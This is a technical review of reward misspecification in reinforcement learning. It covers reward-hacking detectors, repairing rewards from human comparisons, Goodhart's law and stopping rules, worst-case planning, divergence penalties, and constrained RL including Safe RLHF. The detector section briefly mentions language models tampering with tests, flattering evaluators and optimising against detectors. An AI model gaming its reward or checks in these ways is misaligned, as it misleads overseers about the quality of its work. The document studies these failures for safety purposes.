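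The results for wrong weights look encouraging but come from very few policies. The merge task's seven problematic and three acceptable policies form only 21 pairs, so an AUROC of 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 pairs correctly, and 76.2% means 16. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. All three detectors scored 0.824 on this task, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

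Similar actions can also lead to very different outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a glucose controller whose proxy reward favours cheap treatment. The controller usually gives only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy, but it sets a dose 288 times a day, so the small differences add up and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states that the two policies reach would reveal the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising differences in states during training works better than penalising differences in actions, but they did not test the state comparison as a detector.

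The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar blind spot in language models. A model can adopt a flattering tone while barely changing its overall distance from the original model.

### Later detectors

Polynomaly's detectors were an early baseline, and Pan and colleagues expected others to improve on them. Shihab, Akter and Sharma tested six detectors on Atari games, simulated robots, grid worlds and custom tasks in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025). Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The combined detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking episodes, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were real cases. The preprint gives their AUROC as 0.808 in its tables but 0.863 in a figure caption. Neither number is comparable with Polynomaly's, because these detectors classify single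 episodes instead of policies.

The detector most relevant to misweighting flags a drop in the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. This requires access to the true reward, which a designer could plot instead. Another detector flags unusual sequences of actions and needs only a record of normal behaviour. It reached an AUROC of 0.798, but it can't tell whether new behaviour is harmful or useful.

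False alarms are also a bigger problem when hacking is rare. If the detectors kept the same error rates but only 2% of episodes showed hacking, about four in five alarms would be false.

Newer detectors for language models analyse the transcript. *RH-Detect* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to estimate the probability that a user would want to know about the behaviour. The prompt's examples include tampering with tests and flattering evaluators, but none describes an honest trade-off between objectives that uses the wrong weights.

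Pan and colleagues suggest that designers could add a detector to the training objective, but warn that the agent would then optimise against it. A detector that serves as a check should therefore stay out of training.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

When the checks show a fault, people can help correct the reward by comparing episodes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and add a learned correction:

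repaired reward = proxy + g(s, a, s′)

Here g is a neural network that assigns a number to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. It starts at zero. The method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record episodes from this policy and from a reference policy, such as an older controller.
3. Ask a person which episode is better in each pair of one new and one reference episode.
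4. Retrain g on all the comparisons so far.

The method assumes that a person prefers episode 1 to episode 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(R1 − R2)), where R1 and R2 are the episodes' total rewards. It fits the correction g to make the observed choices likely. Two terms in the loss keep g small. One pushes g toward zero on both episodes if the proxy already ranked the pair correctly. The other pushes g toward zero on the preferred episode if the proxy ranked the pair wrongly, so the correction mainly lowers the reward of the other episode. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this design because most known cases of reward hacking involve too much reward for bad behaviour.

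For the warehouse robot, suppose the reference policy makes 5 deliveries an hour with no speeding and 0.1 collisions. Under the faulty weights, it earns 4.5 points and the fast policy earns 12.4. A person prefers the reference, so g must subtract at least 7.9 points from the fast policy. If g learns to subtract them for speeding, the robot loses about 0.66 more points per minute of speeding, which raises the effective weight on speeding from 0.05 to 0.71.

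Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulations. In one, the tomato game, a robot should water every tomato, but all the tomatoes look watered when it stands in a sprinkler.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Comparisons per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato game | Rewards standing in the sprinkler | 361 | Better than every alternative |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | 361 | Equal to learning a reward from scratch |
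| Glucose | Treatment cost replaces health | 1,521 | Better than every alternative |
| Epidemic | Political cost missing | 6,241 | Better than every alternative |

The alternatives included learning a whole reward from comparisons and other ways of correcting the proxy. In the tomato game, the reward learned from scratch still had a fault after 1,800 comparisons. The robot earned reward whenever it entered a square with a tomato, so it stayed at one plant. In all four simulations, the repaired reward led to a better policy than the reference.

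The number of comparisons is the main practical obstacle. At one minute each, 361 comparisons take six hours and 6,241 take 104 hours. In these experiments, a program made the choices using the true reward. People may find it much harder to compare two simulated epidemics of 192 days each.

### When the repair fails

The repair can stop too early. With an effective speeding weight of 0.71, the warehouse robot learns the medium policy, because the slow policy scores highest only when the weight is above 0.75. In the next round, the person prefers the medium policy to the reference and the proxy also scores it higher, so the method makes no further correction and the robot keeps the medium policy, although the slow one is better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a similar example. They also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference, but the proof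 assumes error-free judgements and complete comparisons.

The method also performed worse in the tomato game when the researchers doubled the noise in the judgements, so that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time. It failed to reach near-optimal performance when it started from a random reward, because it needs a proxy that contains some information about the goal. A random reference policy, however, worked about as well as a sensible one.

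A repaired reward is still a proxy. In the glucose simulation, training on it for much longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

Designers can also collect human judgements before deploying an agent. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) generates imaginary behaviour that a learned reward rates highly, then asks people to judge it. In a simple navigation task, the reward trained on these judgements rarely classified unsafe or neutral states as good.

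### Raising the weight instead

One of the repair experiments used a misweighted reward, an epidemic proxy whose penalty for critical cases was 20 times too low. The repair worked and needed fewer comparisons than learning from scratch. But multiplying the penalty's weight by 20 would have restored the true reward exactly, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not include this fix as a baseline. When a log clearly shows which term is too weak, the obvious first step is to change its weight and retrain.

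Designers may raise the wrong weight or raise a weight too far. Suppose the warehouse's designers notice only the collisions, so they raise the collision weight and leave the speeding weight at 0.05. The robot learns the slow policy once the collision weight exceeds 19. Above 100, even the slow policy loses more points than it earns, so the best policy is to stay parked. Raising the weight tenfold, from 5 to 50, solves the problem, but another tenfold increase ends all deliveries. Lee and Kong's skidding car had a similar problem after an increase of only 50%. Designers should raise the weight in steps, retrain with several seeds each time, and monitor the main task as closely as the neglected objective.

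A single weight also stays the same in every situation. If speeding is harmless in an empty aisle but dangerous near people, a learned correction can treat the two situations differently, provided the comparisons include both. However, nobody can read the correction, which was a network with five layers of 512 units in three of the four simulations.

As a compromise, designers can use the comparisons only to choose the weights, as they can with ranked episodes before training. If no set of weights fits a person's consistent judgements, the reward probably lacks a term or measures something wrongly, and they can stop adjusting the weights and look for that fault.

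## How hard to optimise when the weights may be wrong

Designers often have to train an agent before they know whether the reward weights are right. They can reduce the damage from wrong weights by limiting the optimisation. They can stop training early, choose a policy that does acceptably under every plausible set of weights, or keep the agent close to a policy they trust. Each option gives up some reward if the weights are right.

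### Why a proxy helps at first and harms later

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why true reward can rise and then fall during training, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less if the task discounts them. The policy's average reward is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action.

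Suppose a warehouse robot spends half its time in empty aisles and half near people, whatever its speed, and chooses only whether to drive fast or slowly in each place. We can then describe any policy by x, the share of the robot's total time spent driving fast in empty aisles, and y, the share spent driving fast near people. Each can be anything from 0 to 50%, so the achievable policies fill a square. In larger tasks the region has many more dimensions, but it still has flat sides, and its corners are policies that never act at random.

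An hour of fast driving adds 4 deliveries and no collisions in empty aisles, and 3 deliveries and 1 collision near people. Slow driving counts as zero in both places. The intended collision weight is 5, but the designer set it to 2. For x hours of fast driving in empty aisles and y hours near people, the proxy reward is 4x + y and the true reward is 4x − 2y.

Each reward rises fastest in one direction in the square. For the proxy, that direction is (4, 1), or four units of fast driving in empty aisles for every unit of it near people. For the true reward, it is (4, −2), about 41° away. Karwowski and colleagues use this angle to measure how much two rewards differ, after removing differences that no policy can affect. At an angle of zero, the rewards rank all policies identically.

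Suppose training starts at 10% for both shares and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage of training | Fast in empty aisles | Fast near people | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Edge of the square | 50% | 20% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| End | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Inside the square, raising the proxy also raises the true reward, as it does for any angle below 90°. At the edge, the robot already drives fast in every empty aisle, so it can raise the proxy further only by driving fast near people. Training then moves along the edge, and the true reward falls. The best policy, which drives fast only in empty aisles, has a true reward of 2.0.

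A turn isn't always harmful. If the intended collision weight were 2.5, fast driving near people would be worth 0.5 points an hour, and moving along the edge would still raise the true reward. In this square, the turn does harm only if the true reward lies more than 14° from the proxy, on the side that penalises fast driving near people. In a region with many sides, training turns repeatedly, and the proxy gains less per unit of movement after each turn. Karwowski and colleagues show that this makes later turns riskier. A more capable agent can get further along the path, which is consistent with the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues saw with larger networks.

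### How often the true reward fell

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated worlds, including grids, grids with a cliff, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew two rewards at random, treated the first as the true reward, and trained agents on proxies that were weighted sums of the two. The second reward's true weight was zero, so the experiment tested misweighting directly. They increased optimisation in steps by making the agents' choices less random.

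The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The sizes of the drops roughly followed an exponential distribution, so small drops were common and large ones rare. In further tests on randomly generated worlds, the average drop, estimated from fitted trend lines, was between about 0.5% and 3% of the gap between the worst and the best policy. That average includes the many cases with no drop.

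The 19.3% figure is weak evidence about real projects, because designers don't choose rewards at random, but the trends are more useful. Drops were larger and came earlier when the angle between the rewards was larger. Drops were also slightly larger for agents that gave more weight to later rewards. The number of states made no significant difference, so there is no reason to expect the problem to disappear in bigger tasks.

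### When to stop training

The same geometry gives a stopping rule. The designer chooses θ, the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the true reward. After each update, the designer divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy's time shares have moved. The designer stops training when this rate falls below sin θ times the rate at which proxy reward would rise if no edge were in the way. Below that rate, at least one reward within θ of the proxy has started to fall.

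In the square, the proxy rises at a rate of 4.1 in the interior and 1 along the edge. With θ = 41°, the threshold is 0.65 × 4.1, or about 2.7, so training stops at the edge with a true reward of 1.6. If the designer had set θ to 10°, the threshold would have been 0.7, so training would have continued to the corner and the true reward would have dropped to 1.0.

To use the rule, the designer has to know the angle θ and estimate the time shares, which takes a lot of computation and is imprecise in large tasks. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. Finding θ is easier when only one weight is in doubt, because the designer can calculate the angle for each plausible value of that weight and use the largest. For the robot, θ is at most 41° for any intended collision weight between 0 and 5.

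The rule prevented a drop in true reward in every experiment, but it often stopped training while true reward was still rising. The table shows how much true reward was lost this way under one of the two training methods. The other method gave similar results.

| Simulated world | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a preferred path | 41% | 36% |
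| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Randomly generated | 10% | 0.1% |

Even when full training caused a drop in true reward, stopping early usually gave up more true reward than it preserved. The fitted line implies that the stopping rule broke even only when the drop was about 21% of the gap between the worst and best policies, although cases varied widely around it. The rule is a poor default, but it makes sense where a fall in true reward would be unacceptable.

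The alignment researcher John Wentworth commented on the team's blog post (also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*), objecting that the rule assumes the proxy is approximately right everywhere. In the standard examples of Goodhart's law, the proxy is a good guide in familiar situations but useless in new ones. One of the researchers replied that the angle counts all states and actions equally, whereas people usually judge how similar two rewards are from the few situations they have seen, so two rewards that seem close may be at a large angle. For example, a designer who estimated the courier robot's angle from slow test drives would set θ far too low.

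*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where a proxy turns harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. The stopping rule is consistent with this argument, because it works only if someone supplies a correct θ. A designer can calculate θ for a robot with one doubtful weight, but it is hard to see where θ would come from for a system meant to satisfy human preferences in general.

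### Planning for the worst plausible weights

A designer can also choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward over all plausible weights, instead of stopping training early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a training objective for when the true reward could be anywhere within an angle θ of the proxy. The objective is the proxy reward minus a penalty on the component of the policy's time shares perpendicular to the proxy. Every local optimum of this objective is also a global optimum.

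The original warehouse robot example shows how the method works on a short list of policies. Suppose the collision weight is 5 and the right speeding weight could be anything from 0.05 to 1.

| Policy | Reward at 0.05 | Reward at 1 | Worst case | Worst case relative to the fast policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | −2.9 |
| Medium | 12.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 | −0.1 |
| Fast | 12.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

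The slow policy has the best worst case. But speeding only subtracts points, so the worst case for every policy is the highest speeding weight, 1, and the designer could have trained on that weight alone. The method helps only when different policies have different worst weights. It also needs a sensible range of weights. If the collision weight could be as high as 200, the slow policy's worst case would be −10, and the robot would stay parked.

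The last column shows that the worst-case choice depends on the reference point. If we measure every reward relative to the fast policy, that policy scores 0 at every weight and has the best worst case. This subtraction doesn't change the ranking at any single weight, but it reverses the worst-case choice. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out this sensitivity in *Inverse Reward Design* and conclude that worst-case planning needs an explicit reference point. One of their options is to compare each plan with what else is achievable under the same weights. If we subtract the best available reward at each weight, the slow policy falls short by up to 2.9 points, the fast policy by up to 8.5 and the medium policy by only 1.0, so the robot would choose the medium policy.

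### Treating the written weights as evidence

The worst case is only as good as the set of weights behind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a way to infer that set from the weights the designer wrote. They assume that designers tend to write weights that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The probability of writing weights w̃, when the intended weights are w, is proportional to

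exp(β × true reward, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in that environment)

where β expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns the written weights into a probability for each possible set of intended weights. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the possible intended rewards need not be the same set as the rewards the designer could have written.

Suppose a designer wrote a speeding weight of 0.05 after testing the robot in a hall too small for speeding. Every speeding weight would have led to the same behaviour there, so the written weight is no evidence of the intended one. If 0.05 and 1 were equally plausible beforehand, the robot should still treat them as equally plausible, and planning for the worst case would then keep it slow.

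Suppose the designer tested the robot in the full warehouse, where a weight of 0.05 produces the fast policy. Assume β is 1 and the designer was choosing between three weights, one for each policy. A designer whose intended weight was 0.05 would pick the fast policy 51% of the time, while one whose intended weight was 1 would pick it 0.015% of the time. The robot would conclude that the designer almost certainly wanted speed. The method helps with weights that nobody tested, but it reinforces the mistake of a designer who tested a weight and misjudged the result.

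Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the method in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The designer's training map contained no lava, but 5% of the squares on the test map did. Agents that took the reward literally often crossed the lava. Agents that inferred the possible rewards and planned for the worst case reliably avoided it when they could recognise each type of ground. All the methods did much worse when they relied on ground labels from a classifier trained without lava.

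In another version, which is closer to misweighting, two sensors classified every training square the same way, so the agent had no evidence of how the designer meant to divide the weight between them. On the test map, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other as the target. The cautious agent went to a square that both sensors classified as the target.

Caution has a drawback here too, because an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that using the inferred uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions will work better than using it to avoid risk. Their method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the agent can observe, so it handles wrong weights better than missing measurements.

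### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who has an acceptable policy can penalise the new one for moving away from it. Laidlaw and colleagues base their penalty on the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward, measured over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. They train the new policy to maximise

proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² compares the shares of time the two policies spend on each state and action. It divides the squared difference between the two shares by the trusted policy's share, then adds up the results over all states and actions. Because of this division, the penalty is large when the new policy often does what the trusted policy rarely does. A higher correlation allows a smaller penalty.

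Suppose the trusted policy in the square is the starting one, with both shares at 10%. Then r and λ are both about 0.77. The penalised reward is highest when the robot drives fast all the time in empty aisles and 26% of the time near people. This policy has a true reward of 1.5, compared with 0.2 for the trusted policy and 1.0 for the policy trained on the proxy alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the new policy has a higher penalised reward than the trusted one, its true reward is higher too, but they do not prove that such a policy exists. The penalty is also infinite for anything the trusted policy never does, so a robot whose trusted policy never drives fast could not learn to drive fast, even in empty aisles.

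Developers of language models usually penalise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all actions, where p and q are the new and the trusted policy's probabilities. This penalty measures differences in the policies' choices, not in the situations they lead to, so it can stay low even when small changes add up, like those in the glucose controller's doses. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

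They compared the penalties in five tasks. In the chatbot task, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | KL on actions | χ² on time shares | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
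| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

In every task, training on the proxy alone was far worse than keeping the trusted policy. The χ² penalty recovered about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose tasks but only 11% in the epidemic task. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, penalising actions and penalising time shares are equivalent, so the last row shows only the difference between the two formulas, which is small.

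These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer would not have. The theorem covers wrong weights, since it requires only a positive correlation, but the experiments offer less support for this case than the proof does, because none of the five proxies is a simple misweighting.

### When a KL penalty fails

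*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. With light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential curve.

Suppose the chance that a grader overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t³. A model could learn to produce answers that are overrated by more than 10,000 points once in a thousand times instead of once in a trillion. Its average reward would rise by at least 10 points, even if its answers were no better than before, but its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.02. If the chance were e^−t, which is light-tailed, the same change would give a divergence of about 10. With heavy tails, the same gain in reward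 can come from rarer and more extreme errors, which can make the divergence arbitrarily small.

The χ² divergence for the heavy-tailed example is about a million, so the penalty used by Laidlaw and colleagues would rule out this exploit. Their guarantee requires the proxy reward to have finite variance under the trusted policy, which it does here but would not with even heavier tails.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward as far as we like if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. The scores from two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for answers that one of the models overrated. Giving the best one they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny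 fraction of possible answers, so worse errors may exist. Even where the tails are heavy, training may not find the policies that exploit them.

### Wrong weights compared with faulty measurements

Kwa and colleagues mainly study measurement error, but the courier robot's measurements are sound and only a weight is wrong. The robot can have only a limited number of collisions in an hour, so its error of 9 × collisions has no heavy tail. The error could have a heavy tail if the weight were too high on an objective that can take extreme values, such as trading profit.

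The reassuring result does not carry over to wrong weights either, because the errors are not independent of the true reward. Every collision adds 9 points to the courier's error and takes 10 from its true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They distinguish four outcomes of selecting for ever higher values of a proxy:

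| Outcome | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | It reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative |
| Benign | It reaches its maximum, although its correlation with the proxy vanishes |
| Weak | It stays below its maximum |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the outcome is benign even when they depend on each other, as long as the goal varies more than the error. Heavy tails can be much worse. In one example, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter error tail isn't always safer, because in this example it makes the goal fall faster.

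In the courier robot example, the effect of wrong weights depends on how strongly deliveries and collisions are correlated across the available policies. Suppose both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 4 for deliveries and 1 for collisions. If their correlation is 0.5, each extra point of proxy reward raises true reward by 0.3 points on average. With the same weights and a correlation of 0.9, each extra point lowers true reward by 1.4 points on average, so the outcome is strong. A designer can estimate the correlation by plotting deliveries against collisions for the policies from a weight sweep, provided the sweep includes fast policies.

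## Replacing a safety weight with a limit

A warehouse manager may not know how many deliveries a collision is worth, but may know that the warehouse can tolerate at most one collision every five hours. Designers can use that limit directly by training the robot to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping collisions at or below 0.2 an hour. The training procedure finds the collision weight.

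The formal model is called a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost and a limit d to the usual states, actions and rewards:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the policy's average task reward and J_C is its average cost. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gives two reasons for preferring a limit to a fixed penalty. First, no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. Second, even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not keep the agent safe while it learns.

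### How training finds the weight

The Lagrangian method trains the agent on the task reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is an adjustable weight. After measuring the current policy's average cost C, it updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The weight rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while the agent is below it, but never goes below zero. The step size η sets how fast the weight changes.

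Suppose the warehouse removes the speeding term and limits collisions to 0.2 an hour. Training starts at λ = 5 with η = 10, and we assume training finds the best policy after each update.

| Update | λ | Slow earns | Medium earns | Fast earns | Policy learned | Collisions | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 | Fast | 1.0 | 13 |
| 2 | 13 | 8.7 | 10.1 | 5.0 | Medium | 0.3 | 14 |
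| 3 | 14 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 4.0 | Medium | 0.3 | 15 |
| 8 | 19 | 8.1 | 8.3 | −1.0 | Medium | 0.3 | 20 |
| 9 | 20 | 8.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 | Slow or medium | 0.1 or 0.3 | 19 or 21 |

The fast policy exceeds the limit by 0.8 collisions, so λ rises by 8. The medium policy exceeds it by only 0.1, so λ then rises by 1 at each update until the slow and medium policies tie at 20. From there, λ moves back and forth by 1 and the robot alternates between the two policies.

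Using each policy half the time gives an average of 0.2 collisions and 12 deliveries an hour. Alone, the medium policy breaks the limit, and the slow one stays below it but makes only 10 deliveries. The designer therefore has to keep both policies and alternate between them, rather than save whichever one the robot has at the end of training. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that the best policy under a limit may have to act at random, which is never necessary when an agent maximises a single reward.

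The original collision weight of 5 was enough only because the speeding term was also holding collisions down.

The limit also protects against dilution. If the warehouse adds the punctuality bonus, the slow and medium policies tie at λ = 35 instead of 20. The update raises λ to 35, and collisions stay at 0.2 an hour. A fixed collision weight of 21 kept the robot slow before the bonus, but with the bonus the robot would switch to the medium policy and collide three times as often.

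The designer still has to choose η. Suppose η is 1,000 and the robot can also stay parked. The first update raises λ from 5 to 805, at which parking scores higher than driving. A parked robot has no collisions, so λ then falls by 200 at each update. After four such updates it is back at 5, and the robot drives fast again. The robot averages exactly 0.2 collisions an hour, as required, but only 3.6 deliveries.

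Real training changes the policy more gradually, but λ can still oscillate. In tests on groups of agents, *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports very different performance with step sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common remedy, PID control, which also accounts for the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. But *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning.

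### Limits and fixed penalties in control tasks

Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to find fixed penalties that produce a specified behaviour. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small video-game arena while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, standing in lava at most 1% of the time and running low on energy at most 1% of the time. They tried seven penalties for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination.

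| Requirements | Agents trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did the task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did the task well |

They then replaced the penalties with limits. The agent learned the task and obeyed the limit when it had only one at a time. With five limits at once, the five λ values took up so much of the total weight that the agent obeyed every limit but never learned to reach the goal.

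To fix this, Roy and colleagues added a sixth requirement, that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes. As long as the agent fell short of that, the λ for this requirement could also increase the weight on the main reward. The agent then learned the task and met all five limits. The method also worked with four limits in a much larger game world, although the agent needed up to 50 million training steps.

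This is good evidence that a grid of fixed penalties becomes impractical as requirements multiply, but weaker evidence that limits make better use of training. The agents with fixed penalties trained for 3 million steps, while those with five limits trained for 10 million and had the extra success requirement. Some of the 343 failures might have been successes with the longer training and the extra requirement.

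*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) compares fixed penalties with a Lagrangian method more directly. The agent had to stay safe with at least a required probability. Both fixed penalties failed to reach it, while the Lagrangian method roughly did but oscillated when the requirement was 90%. The paper tested only two penalties, so a higher one might have worked.

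Fixed penalties also transfer poorly between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for eight fixed weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five simulated tasks. The highest weight that left the agent with at least 75% of its unpenalised return was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. By that standard, a weight of 10 would be tolerable in four of the tasks and too high in the fifth.

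OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a widely used set of tests for learning under limits. A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to a running total, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per 1,000-step episode. They trained agents with PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms, with and without a Lagrangian limit. They also tested CPO, which recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update. The table shows averages over 18 environments, relative to PPO without a limit.

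| Method | Task return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO with Lagrangian limit | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian limit | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost but lost at least two thirds of the return. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because agents trained without a limit earned many of their points by driving through hazards. Some of it came from a failure to learn, as with the four-legged robot, which could walk when trained without a limit but with one earned a return of 0.00 under PPO and 0.05 under TRPO. Ray and colleagues did not test fixed penalties, so their results show that training can enforce a limit, but not that a limit works better than a well-chosen weight.

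### Safe RLHF

Chatbot developers face a similar conflict between making answers helpful and making them harmless. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from people's choices between answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) adds a limit on harm.

Dai and colleagues first asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. Dai and colleagues then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the safety judgements. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

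Ideally, no answer would have a positive cost. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead. They set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, and adjusted λ during training.

Safe RLHF compared its adjustable weight on cost with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each trained model's answers against those of the original model, Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than the adjustable weight did.

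That last result is surprising because, if training always found the best policy, the right fixed weight would do as well as a limit, apart from ties like the robot's at 20. The advantage could come from reaching a good weight that was not among the seven tried, or from changing the weight during training. Training another model with λ fixed at its final value would help distinguish these explanations.

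After three rounds, the share of answers to the test prompts that human judges rated harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. The limit doesn't account for the whole drop, because each round also used new human judgements, and from the second round on, researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Dai and colleagues did not take a model with a fixed weight through the same three rounds.

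Later researchers have mostly tried to strengthen the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model is likely to meet the limit, and replaces that limit with one that should hold with high confidence. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims to keep every policy used during training, as well as the final one, safe with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes each answer.

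*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead returns to a fixed penalty. A limit does not prevent every collapse, since Li and colleagues also saw large losses of correctness when they combined rewards through constraints.

### Choosing the limit

One objection is that this only replaces one arbitrary number with another, because someone has to choose the limit d instead of a weight.

However, the limit is usually easier to discuss because it describes behaviour. Roy and colleagues make it easier still by assigning a cost of 1 when an unwanted event occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of time the event occurs, so a limit might be that the agent spends at most 1% of its time in lava. A limit of −3 on the output of a cost model is much harder to interpret.

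Designers can also use the final λ to check the limit they chose. For the warehouse robot, λ = 20 means that allowing 0.01 more collisions an hour would gain 0.2 deliveries an hour, or 20 deliveries per extra collision. The warehouse estimated earlier that one collision is as bad as losing 25 deliveries. By that estimate the limit is too loose, and the warehouse should lower it to 0.1, which makes the robot drive slowly all the time.

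Limits can also be too strict. In one test, Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The limit's weight, λ, kept growing until training collapsed. Rescaling the weights so that they always summed to 1 prevented the collapse, and the agent recovered once the researchers set a feasible limit.

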